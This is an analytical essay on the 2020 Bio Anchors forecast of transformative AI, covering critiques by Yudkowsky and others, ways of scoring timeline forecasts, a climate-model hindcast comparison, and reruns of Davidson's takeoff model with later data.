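Cotra could defensibly expect slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured, but the size of her adjustment was poorly supported. Even her fastest rate was slower than both series she cited, and her slowest was slower than the bottom of Christiano's range. She was open about this, which let readers correct her but did not make her estimate any better.

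Two other simplifications made the date later. Cotra's model kept the probability of short horizons fixed, although she wrote that a more accurate model would raise it over time. She expected researchers to get better at shortening horizons, making a horizon of a few minutes more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She also left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative. The defender of Bio Anchors in the *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* thread considers this omission the main reason that its timelines were too long. Alexander disagrees, because this kind of self-improvement has barely begun to have an effect, and attributes most of the error to the rate of algorithmic progress.

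### A complicated model with a few important inputs

An early critic who writes as nostalgebraist thought that the detail about brains and worms hid a much simpler argument. As Alexander summarises the criticism, the report amounted to the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser computer chips, would continue indefinitely. If it does, people will eventually be able to afford any amount of computation, including enough to rerun evolution. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra admitted she had done little research.

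Alexander replied that the continuation of Moore's Law was only one of many background assumptions, and that the model was useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. But he agreed with nostalgebraist that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two numbers, and he thought the important one was algorithmic progress, the one mentioned in the aside.

Any model that divides a distance by a speed depends heavily on the speed. This isn't a flaw in itself, but it matters whether the forecaster puts her effort into the inputs that have the most effect. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) notes that, by Cotra's own account, she spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. Nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes, complained that she "spent time on the wrong things".

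The illustrative dates above support this complaint only in part. For the medium anchor, replacing a yearly improvement factor of 1.3 with the 1.7 that Hernandez and Brown had measured brings the date forward by five years. Going from the long anchor to the short one brings it forward by seventeen years. Given what people knew in 2020, the requirement was the larger uncertainty. But it was much harder to reduce, because nobody could run an experiment to learn which anchor was right, whereas someone could have collected more data on algorithms in a few weeks.

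Alexander is right that removing all the anchors except the medium one barely changes the median, because Cotra's weights balance around the middle. If we list the anchors from least to most compute and add up their weights, the total is 35% before the medium anchor and 65% after it, so the median falls within it. Alexander also argues that the differences between horizons matter very little compared with algorithmic progress, because the model covers about twelve powers of ten. But the short and long anchors are seven powers of ten apart, more than half of that range, and someone who gave most of the weight to the short horizon would have got a much earlier date.

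Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote in 2022 that the model was overconfident because Cotra had used single fixed values for important inputs, including how fast computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve. He argued that she should have used distributions that change over time.

In the illustrative table, the short anchor is reached in 2037 if the improvement is 1.3 a year, so a forecaster who is certain of that rate gives it no chance of being reached by 2036. A forecaster who thinks 1.3 and 1.7 are equally likely gives it a 50% chance. Because the short anchor has a weight of 20%, this adds ten percentage points to the probability of transformative AI by 2036. The effect in Cotra's model would be smaller and smoother, because each of her anchors covers a wide range of FLOP and some of that range is already reached before 2036.

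Cotra's conservative and aggressive versions partly answer his objection, because she varied the inputs together in them. The simple average of her three figures for 2036 is 22%, close to her best guess of 18%. If those two versions covered the real uncertainty, using single values did limited damage. But if she misjudged the range, a more sophisticated treatment of it would not have helped.

Hobbhahn's own version of the model gave a median of 2036 for when the computation would be affordable, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 75% chance by 2052. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he then made his personal forecast somewhat later to allow for things the model leaves out, such as wars, pandemics and economic disruption. He still thought 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period. He had two more years of data than Cotra, so his answer doesn't prove that she should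 have reached it in 2020.

A commenter has suggested that the late date may be due to social pressure, which more or less fixed the conclusion in advance. On this account, if Cotra had chosen a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the result sounding reasonable. The commenter wasn't sure this had happened and didn't accuse her of deliberate deception. The suggestion would be hard to test, but if it is true, we can't learn much about what she would have published by correcting one input and rerunning the model.

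### What other forecasts were available

Soundness also depends on what other methods existed. Some informed people already expected AGI much sooner. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* described a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Eight people each drew a curve showing their probability of AGI by each year, without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

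Five of the eight medians were within two years of 2034, and the commenter thinks the forecasts have held up well. But the forecasters were drawing what they already believed, so a reader who doubted 2034 had no assumptions to examine. The forecasts were also for AGI, and their apparent success depends on what people expect now, because there is no agreement that AGI has arrived.

Open Philanthropy also published a formal alternative to Bio Anchors that gave much later dates. This model, based on "semi-informative priors", estimates the chance of AGI mainly from how long people have worked on comparable problems before succeeding. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the model's estimates as 8% by 2036 and 18% by 2100. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the foundation, wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* that he found Bio Anchors the most informative forecast of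 transformative AI, though he thought its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable.

Cotra's structure was therefore a reasonable choice for 2020, if one accepts that the computation in brains is evidence about the computation that AI needs, a premise Yudkowsky rejected entirely.

### Has the forecast failed?

As of October 2026, nobody has built software that makes the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. Cotra, who gave such software an 18% chance of arriving by 2036, did not expect it to exist yet, and neither did most people with shorter timelines. The argument against her forecast is therefore based on what people now predict will happen.

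Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and says that later dates come mostly from people who think today's methods will hit a dead end. If those people are right, Cotra's date could still prove accurate, but her model's assumption that today's methods keep improving would be wrong. Metaculus forecasters are near the early end of Alexander's range. In July 2026, the site listed a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900 forecasters.

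Other forecasts are closer to Cotra's. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports an April and May survey of an expert panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute set a high bar for AGI, which had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

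The 2050 date in that survey is conditional, so it doesn't mean that the panel gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050. The panel's implied chance is roughly half of 80%, or 40%. Cotra gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100, so her 2020 forecast was slightly more aggressive than the panel's 2026 forecast, though for a different event. The panel may well be wrong, and the institute has said recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But the panel's answers make it hard to claim that informed people have all abandoned forecasts of around 2050.

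A commenter in the *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* thread defended the date by quoting Cotra's definition. Cotra had called it a very extreme standard, because most economists would consider even 6% growth implausible this century. He thought a median of about 2050 for this event was still reasonable and that nothing had falsified the report. His own median was about 2045.

Most of the shorter forecasts use a different definition from Cotra's. AGI could arrive in 2032 and transformative AI not until the 2040s, for example if factories, laboratories and power stations take a long time to build. But slow adoption can't explain the whole gap, because Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable, so transformative AI would exist by her standard even if companies were slow to install it. That assumption also makes her forecast harder to score,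 since a judge may have to estimate how fast the economy would have grown if everyone had used the software.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median earlier, to 2040, and Alexander guesses that it is even earlier now. In a more recent interview with Robert Wiblin, she said there was a "pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world would look as different from today's as today's does from the world of hunter-gatherers, because AI would have automated all intellectual activity. This isn't a median, but a world that had changed so much would probably have passed her threshold for transformative AI some years before. Her change of view is good evidence that she now thinks the 2020 forecast was too late, but it doesn't show when transformative AI will come.

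Cotra gave only about a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031. If it does, the odds will shift by 5 to 1 in favor of someone who gave that period 50%, compared with 2.8 to 1 for an arrival by 2036. If it arrives in 2045, her median will have been five years too late, and the people who now call the 2050s implausible will have to explain why it didn't arrive by the earlier dates they predicted.

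## Yudkowsky's critique: a correction without a rival model

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected Cotra's whole method, not just her inputs. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations. In the earliest, set in 1988, Yudkowsky talks to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had estimated from the workings of the retina that the human brain does about 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and, in Yudkowsky's telling, concluded that strong AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive then.

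Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one with a given amount of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph for the first but nothing for the other two. To show why the forecast fails without them, Yudkowsky imagines a law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if we were certain of this law, we couldn't work out when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

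Cotra had used biology to supply the missing number. Yudkowsky thought biology couldn't supply it, because brains and machines use computation so differently. He compared computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that such a prediction would be silly because we know something about how brains and chips use energy. He argued that if we knew as much about how brains and future AGIs use computation, Cotra's comparison would look just as silly.

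Karnofsky replied that same month that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI got systematically better as it used more power, if its consumption were just coming within a few powers of ten of the brain's, and if there were no better measure. He thought computation was the better measure. This is a good reason to expect computation to matter, but it doesn't show that a machine needs about as much as a brain does.

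### New methods

Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find methods that needed less computation than the one Cotra used for her estimate. He recalled someone calculating, in about 2006, that evolution had used some 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain. He had dismissed the figure as absurdly high, because the only advantage of rerunning evolution was that nobody would need to know how to design a mind. Researchers later turned to gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors and needs far less computation. Yudkowsky argued that anyone could have foreseen a more efficient method, though he didn't claim to have foreseen gradient descent itself. He reasoned that knowledge accumulates, so an estimate based on today's best method will tend to be too high.

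Cotra had already accounted for better algorithms in her model, as a steady fall in the computation required. Yudkowsky replied that researchers also switch to new methods, besides making existing ones more efficient. As a test, he pointed out that if the requirement halves every two to three years, methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone with 50 times the computation should have been able to match any AI of 2021 using only the techniques of 2006. He didn't believe this, because in 2006 researchers were just learning how to train networks more than a few layers deep. In the dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy insists that its model fits the past very well, but Yudkowsky left its explanation blank because he couldn't predict what it would be.

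In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano described a comparison from chess. With modern algorithms, someone could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Over roughly twenty years, that means the computation required halved about every three and a half years, the slowest rate in Cotra's model. But when Christiano asked what it would take to play at the level of 2015, algorithms looked far more important, because the old ones basically couldn't reach that level with any amount of computation.

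The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on whether we measure how much compute new methods need for an old task or how much old methods would need for a new one. Cotra needed the second measurement, but her image-recognition data provided the first, so Yudkowsky was right that there was a serious gap.

### The record of failure

The essay's subtitle calls biological forecasting "The Trick That Never Works", but its main example of failure, Moravec's forecast, is disputed. Christiano quoted a passage in which Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. He took Moravec to be predicting large effects from AI between those dates. Kokotajlo skimmed Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, and found him forecasting a personal computer as powerful as the brain within 40 years (by 2028) and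 machines that surpass people in every important way within 50 (by 2038). Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised an earlier, worse forecast when he wrote again in 1998, but the passages Kokotajlo found are from the 1988 book. If he and Christiano are reading Moravec correctly, the forecast hasn't failed yet.

Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that people always predict strong AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of 2050, fits it exactly. Karnofsky answered that the law is less accurate than this fit suggests, and that the report hadn't forced its readers to any particular date. His own median was forty years away, while some people he knew had used the report to reach fifteen or less. A commenter who fitted a line to past forecasts agreed that they didn't match the law well, although the match improved when he dropped dates after 2100.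 Even if the law were perfect, it would only describe how forecasters pick dates. That is a reason to check the inputs Cotra could most easily have adjusted, including algorithmic progress, but it doesn't show that 2050 is wrong.

Yudkowsky has made some bad predictions himself. In 1999 he wrote that the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at every stage of his career. He raised the 1999 forecast himself in the 2021 essay, and objected to people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could do better. His record is a reason to give less weight to his intuitions about dates, but it doesn't affect whether the comparison with 20 watts is good.

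Cotra listed many ways she might be wrong and gave several alternative calculations. Yudkowsky also complained that this care would make readers trust the result more, when they should have concluded that the uncertainty was large enough to discard the calculation. Karnofsky objected that Open Philanthropy had posted the report on a forum as a draft for comment, left it as a set of Google documents, and never presented it as anything more. Neither had evidence of how much the report's length and thoroughness had influenced readers.

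### Can a bound be wrong?

Karnofsky's main defence was that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption the report doesn't make. Cotra had considered that someone might develop TAI by a completely different method. She argued that by the time developers can afford to train TAI in the expensive way she describes, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. On this reading, the report gives a soft upper limit on how late TAI is likely to arrive, rather than a precise date.

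Let T be the year when TAI arrives and B the year when developers can afford the expensive route. If that route works, and someone takes it as soon as they can afford it, T can't be later than B. Therefore

P(T ≤ 2050) ≥ P(B ≤ 2050 and the route works).

If developers have a 60% chance of being able to afford the route by 2050, and the route would then have a 70% chance of working, the probability of TAI by 2050 is at least 42%. Cheaper methods can only raise that probability. So Yudkowsky's argument about new methods is consistent with the bound, and suggests only that the true date is some way earlier than the bound implies.

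But Yudkowsky attacked the bound's weakest assumption, that the route works. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he guessed that if researchers enlarged the GPT design to Cotra's brain-like size and trained it with the methods of the time, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at roughly the level he expected of GPT-4. Nobody has run that experiment. Developers have since built models much better than GPT-4, but they also changed how they train and run them, so we can't tell from these models what the original design and methods would have achieved. Karnofsky thought only that something fairly close to that design would probably work, given enough computation and decades of further innovation.

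The bound could also fail if the route needs more computation than Cotra estimated, or if developers can afford it but lack something else they need. She expected her model to be too optimistic about the next few years, when a lack of data, testing or regulatory approval might delay them.

If TAI arrives in 2031, an upper limit of 2050 will have been correct, but so would a limit of 2500. Someone who defends the report as a bound therefore can't claim much credit when TAI comes early. They also have to show that the bound was tight enough for people to learn something from it. A bound is seriously in doubt only if the date passes, developers can afford the computation, and TAI still doesn't exist.

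Another difficulty with this defence is that Cotra didn't use her numbers only as a bound. She wrote that the reasonable way to read them was as "a rough central estimate" of when TAI would come, because she thought that some distortions in the model made its dates too early and roughly offset the chance of finding a method that needed less compute. Karnofsky quoted this passage in his reply. His own median was about 2060, ten years after hers, and he attributed the difference to caution and to the burden of proof on anyone predicting something so extraordinary. An upper bound of 2050 can't support a median of 2060. The bounding argument reasonably defends Cotra's calculation, but not the dates that she and Karnofsky drew from it.

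Yudkowsky has his imaginary Open Philanthropy raise a similar problem with his own position. It asks how he can know that the calculation's date for AGI is too late if the calculation is no evidence of when AGI will come. His character answers that there is "some justice to that" and revises his position. He now holds that the biological estimate is nearly worthless as evidence and, separately, that a model of his own leads him to expect AGI sooner. He never set out that model, so readers could check his criticisms of Cotra but not the basis for his own view of the date.

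Yudkowsky came closest to offering an alternative when he suggested thinking of two biological anchors, the computation evolution used to produce brains and the much smaller amount needed to run one brain. As knowledge grows, the least computation needed to build an AGI falls from the first amount towards the second, and he thought gradient descent had already reduced it by ten orders of magnitude. But he called this a clever argument for people determined to anchor on biology, and advised them not to calculate dates with it.

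Christiano thought that anyone who says a forecasting method doesn't work should name the method they are comparing it with. As far as he could tell, forecasts based on biology had done fairly well next to the alternatives. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, argued that a forecast based on inputs should give computation the most attention, because over the history of AI it has grown by many powers of ten, while human research effort has grown by only a few. These are fair objections to using Yudkowsky's essay as a forecast, but they don't answer his complaint about Cotra's starting number, because the best available method may still be a bad one.

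### Did the new paradigm arrive?

Many people who once expected AGI around the middle of the century now agree with Yudkowsky that this was too late. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, someone who oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 said that in late 2021 he saw a 50% chance of TAI by 2060, and that he now put more than 50% on TAI by about 2031. This is strong evidence that informed opinion has moved towards Yudkowsky's view, but weaker evidence about when TAI will come.

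He could also be right about the direction for the wrong reason. Alexander argued in February 2026 that the change of paradigm Yudkowsky expected hadn't come, and that algorithms had improved faster within the existing one than Cotra assumed. A LessWrong user replied that the change had come in the form of test-time compute, which means letting a model do much more computation while it works on an answer. The user wrote that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The user conceded that test-time compute didn't feel quite like the invention of the Transformer, but argued that it had changed how performance grows with computation, which was the relationship Cotra relied on.

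A commenter disagreed about the importance of test-time compute. He thought that it had given developers about two years of progress almost free, but that it soon costs more than hiring people, and that the reinforcement learning behind it is at least a thousand times less efficient than ordinary training. So he didn't expect it to change the long-run trend much.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a paradigm, but Yudkowsky's 2021 essay makes that question less important. He wrote that even a modest improvement within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half in two years. He also allowed that if the world ended by about 2025, the technology might be much like that of 2021, and he expected a really different paradigm mainly if AGI took until 2040. So the survival of deep learning in 2026 doesn't refute him, but his more distinctive claim,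 that AGI would come by a route nobody in 2021 could describe, has little support so far.

### Accuracy alone

The same reply to Alexander said that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct. By that standard, it said, Cotra's forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's was much better, regardless of how hard the task was. A footnote added that this was how it looked at the moment, which is an important qualification because nobody knows the result yet.

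Yudkowsky's better argument is about Cotra's method and doesn't depend on when TAI arrives. Rough estimates often work surprisingly well because their errors partly cancel. If you multiply five guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2 raised to the power √5, or about 4.7. It would be wrong by a factor of 32 if every guess were wrong in the same direction. But this cancellation only helps if each guess is connected to what you are estimating, because if one guess could be wrong by any amount, the answer could be too.

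Averaging several anchors doesn't remove that problem. The reply gives the example of an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5% next year, with a low scenario in which Christ returns and people stop working, and a high scenario in which aliens share their technology. The two extremes might cancel out and leave a sensible figure in the middle, but a prime minister who saw them would wonder how the economist had arrived at the rest. This author thinks the evolution anchor should have raised the same doubts about the rest of the forecast, because most of its computation takes place in nematode worms, whose thinking has no obvious connection with how humans evolved.

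This criticism is too harsh on the evolution anchor, which makes some sense as a very high ceiling. Cotra also argued for each anchor separately, so a bad one doesn't automatically discredit the others. But the criticism does rebut the defense that the report's high and low anchors cancel out, because even if they do, that isn't evidence that the middle anchors are right.

A commenter on the reply retold an old story about a retired engineer who marks a broken machine with chalk, then bills the company $5 for making the mark and $495 for knowing where to make it. The commenter thought that a 169-page report is the $5 part, since any bureaucracy can order one, and that readers should ignore how impressive it looks and care only about "stepwise validity and final accuracy". This test is stricter than accuracy alone because each step of the reasoning also has to hold, and more useful because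 a critic can check the steps now. Cotra's treatment of algorithmic progress does badly on it. So does Yudkowsky's date, because he didn't publish the steps that led to it.

### Scoring "I don't know, but your date is too late"

A forecaster who gives no probabilities can't have a Brier or log score. Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't tried to produce a median and that naming particular years was a harmful habit, but he admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. Taken literally, this commits him to a better than even chance of AGI before 2050. An arrival in 2027 would support that claim, but so would one in 2048, only two years before Cotra's median of 2050. If we score only whether AGI arrives before her median, he gets the same credit for both.

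One response is to infer a date from other things he has said. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022, soon after the release of ChatGPT, he tweeted about whether a child conceived then would live to see kindergarten. A commenter in the *Contradict my take* thread calculated that such a child would reach kindergarten in September 2028, took the tweet's phrase "may have a fair chance" to mean about 50%, and put Yudkowsky's median at 2028 to 2030. The commenter guessed that Cotra's median for AI that could kill everyone and run the economy without people was about 2056, somewhat later than her 2050 median for TAI.

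The commenter set the break-even date at 2037, so an earlier arrival would favour Yudkowsky and a later one would favour Cotra. The commenter gave a 55% chance that such an AI would exist by then, and so considered Yudkowsky very slightly ahead.

The break-even date depends on how we measure the error. If we take 2029 as Yudkowsky's median and 2056 as Cotra's, and count the years between each median and the arrival, the break-even date is halfway between them, in about 2042. If we compare waiting times from 2020 instead, Yudkowsky predicted a wait of 9 years and Cotra one of 36. A wait of 18 years is twice his and half hers, so the break-even date is 2038. An arrival in 2040 would be closer to Yudkowsky's median in years (11 against 16) but closer to Cotra's as a ratio (2.2 against 1.8). If we count from the start of 2023, just after the tweet, the break-even date by ratio is 2037, the commenter's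 figure.

Neither scale is always the right one, because in a model like Cotra's, a mistake about how much computation TAI needs moves the date by a fixed number of years, while a mistake about the rate of progress multiplies the wait. A proper score would also depend on how widely each person spread their probability across possible dates, which nobody knows for Yudkowsky.

There are more basic reasons to distrust the comparison. Astral Codex Ten notes that Yudkowsky didn't offer Caplan those odds entirely seriously, and Yudkowsky has said that the bet doesn't necessarily represent a firm view. A "fair chance" needn't mean 50%. The bet and the tweet were also about everyone dying, whereas the comparison with Cotra is about an AI that *could* kill everyone, which might exist for years without doing so. The commenter conceded that both predictions were partly jokes, but didn't think people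 should be treated better for joking than for writing a hundred-page report. Another participant objected that whether we believe Yudkowsky predicted 2028 to 2030 should depend on the evidence that he did, not on whether the result seems fair.

Yudkowsky replied that admitting ignorance is better than saying a lot of false things. His answer to Cotra, as he summarised it, was that neither of them knew the date and her premises were clearly false, but if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. When someone objected that he could have stopped at rejecting the premises, he said there was "a certain justice" in asking a critic which way the error goes.

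The commenter still objected that Yudkowsky had attacked the 2050 date far more strongly than he had attacked very early dates, and was now calling the people who had believed it fools. The commenter argued that this would be very unfair if AGI arrived after 2037, so Yudkowsky must be confident that it won't. Yudkowsky answered that he had been telling people for years to stop trading timelines at all. The commenter's objection is a good point against the way Yudkowsky has talked about the date since, but not against his criticism of the biological premises, which would be just as strong if AGI arrived in 2060.

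In the 2021 essay, he also argues against treating 2050 as the modest choice. A character called Humbali tells him that, since he might be wrong, he should spread his probability more widely and so move his median towards Open Philanthropy's. Yudkowsky asks what Humbali would think of someone whose median was 50,000 years away. That forecast spreads probability much more widely, but it implies about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which Humbali has to admit is overconfident. Doubting your own forecast is therefore not in itself a reason to move towards 2050.

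A forecaster can say "I don't know" in a way that is useful to other people. A commenter on the LessWrong reply to Alexander described having to estimate, in 2015, the size of the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. He persuaded his bosses to publish no figure, explained why in the introduction, and gave readers a flowchart of what might happen and how they could respond in each case.

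## Running the old model with later data

A model's answer may be wrong because of its structure or its inputs. One way to find out which is to keep the structure, replace the inputs with figures measured later, and see whether the answer becomes accurate. The teacher in the school fair example did this with the parent's calculation and got within two guests of the true attendance.

Alexander has applied this test to Bio Anchors and thinks the model's structure passes. But nobody knows yet when transformative AI will arrive, so he could not check the model's output against the actual date. Climate scientists have run the same test on projections whose outcomes are known, and their results show what the test can prove.

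### Seventeen climate projections

A projection of global warming combines a forecast of *forcing* with an estimate of how much the planet warms for a given amount of it. Forcing is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. The economist McKitrick (2020), who often criticises climate models, splits projections the same way and notes that the emissions forecasts come from outside the climate model.

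Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), examined 17 projections that climate modellers had published between 1970 and 2001. They used only the years after publication, because modellers can tune a model to fit the past. They first compared projected and observed warming over time. Then they compared warming per unit of forcing, using the formula

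implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If a modeller expected too many emissions, both changes will be too large, but their ratio may still be right.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming over time. Once the researchers allowed for the actual forcing, the total rose to 14, because five more projections became consistent and one no longer was.

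The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen of NASA, which featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario he called perhaps the "most plausible" gave about 54% more warming than people later observed. But forcing in that scenario also grew 27% faster than it did in reality, largely because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so his model warmed roughly 21% too much per unit of forcing, an excess within the uncertainty of the observations.

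The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 means a perfect match and anything below 0 means the projection did worse than assuming no change.

| | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Projections consistent with observations | 10 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Average skill | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Hansen's middle scenario (1988) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Mitchell's projection (1970) | 0.91 | 0.41 |

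The average didn't change because the correction worsened some projections as much as it improved others. Mitchell's was one of several early models that left out the time oceans take to absorb heat, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. These two errors roughly cancelled in Mitchell's model, so its temperatures were nearly right.

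The test also has limits. In another of Hansen's scenarios, governments cut emissions drastically and forcing stays roughly constant after 2000. This projection failed both comparisons, but Hausfather and colleagues attribute the second failure to their method. Because oceans respond slowly, the ratio no longer isolates the physics when forcing follows a very different path from the real one.

RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that current models are probably getting things right "for mostly the right reasons". The evidence supports this, because the researchers applied one rule to all 17 projections and compared the results with measured temperatures. They also had good reason to excuse errors about emissions, because climate modellers aren't expected to predict the politics, technology and economic growth that emissions depend on.

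### Davidson's model

For AI, Alexander relies on a later version of Cotra's model. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, adds feedback that Cotra had left out, in which AI speeds up its own development before it can do everything people can. AI takes over some of the work of designing algorithms and chips, so both improve faster, and investors spend more on AI as its economic value becomes obvious.

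Davidson's model depends on how much AI can do at each level of effective compute. He assumed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His starting point for the full requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Because of the feedback, AI crosses this gap quickly in the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives his estimate as about three years, with AI far beyond human ability within another year.

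According to Alexander, adding the feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. With its original settings, Davidson's interactive model gives a slightly earlier date of about 2040 for AI that could do all the work people do. Even 2043 now seems late to Alexander, so he looked for the main error elsewhere.

### The report card

Alexander found it in a 2025 "report card" on Davidson's model, which he attributes to John Crox. The report card uses Epoch's estimates of how fast AI's inputs grew. As Alexander presents the results, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but left out the trend towards longer training runs. They also badly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting efficiency to grow 1.3-fold a year when it grew about 3-fold. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. When Crox ran Davidson's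 model with the new numbers, Alexander writes, it gave 2030.

The original appears to be *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 post that describes the same exercise with somewhat different numbers. It puts the growth of effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's model. The more important difference is that Crox reaches 2030 by making two changes to the model, and gives the result of each separately.

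| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in computation and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for full automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The faster growth rates alone leave the date more than four years after 2030. To reach 2030, Crox also had to cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

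Crox inferred this new requirement rather than measuring it. He assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated that they had taken about 10²⁷ effective FLOP to train. He then used Davidson's curve to calculate the amount needed to automate all the tasks. Crox admits that the 2.5% is "hard to ground empirically", though he cites tests in which AI systems matched human researchers working for about four hours. He calls the change in growth rates uncontroversial and the change in the requirement more debatable. Alexander mentions only the growth rates in his summary.

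Even those take some judgment to enter, because Davidson's model calculates algorithmic progress from the growth in researchers and computing power. Crox kept Davidson's assumption about how much progress that growth produces, an exponent of 1.25, and raised the growth to 2.4-fold a year. This makes algorithmic progress about threefold a year, since 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3. He could have got the same rate by making research more productive instead, but the model might then have behaved differently once AI began to do the research.

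The 2030 figure also depends less on the structure of Davidson's model than Alexander implies. Crox gives it as a mean, with full automation arriving in 2026 in his aggressive scenario (which leaves less than three months), in 2027 or 2028 in his central one, and in about 2035 in his conservative one. He calculated these scenarios in separate spreadsheets that omit most of the feedback Davidson had added, and he manually slowed the growth of computation because developers will eventually run short of money.

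Few people seem to have checked the exercise. An early commenter on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* was puzzled that nobody was discussing it, but said they had not examined its logic closely either.

### How much of the error was avoidable?

Alexander's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the error Cotra could have avoided in 2020. He writes that GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train and that the model has to cross about twelve powers of ten. That leads to 10³⁵, close to Cotra's medium anchor. If effective compute grows by a factor g every year, the crossing takes

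t = 12 / log₁₀ g years.

If annual growth is 3.6-fold and algorithms improve 1.3-fold, physical computation grows about 2.8-fold. We can replace the 1.3 with the 1.7 that her main source, Hernandez and Brown, measured (the computation needed halves every 16 months) and keep everything else the same.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The old forecast | 3.6 | 21.6 |
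| Old forecast, with algorithms halving the requirement every 16 months | 4.7 | 18.0 |
| Old forecast, with algorithms improving 3-fold a year | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Epoch's estimates for everything | 10.7 | 11.7 |

The old forecast is 9.9 years longer than the one using Epoch's estimates. Cotra could have removed 3.6 of those years by using her source's figure unchanged, so about 36% of the error was avoidable in this sense. Most of the rest came from algorithms improving faster than her source had measured. She had reasons for choosing a slower rate than her source's, so her choice may still have been defensible.

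In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, someone who is evidently Alexander goes further in reply to a critic. He argues that Cotra's date would still have been "way too late" even if she had rounded Hernandez and Brown's figure up instead of down. If she had raised the rate by the same proportion as she lowered it, her model would have had algorithms improving about 2.2-fold a year and the crossing taking 15.4 years. That is still nearly four years too long, but the change removes more than 60% of the error.

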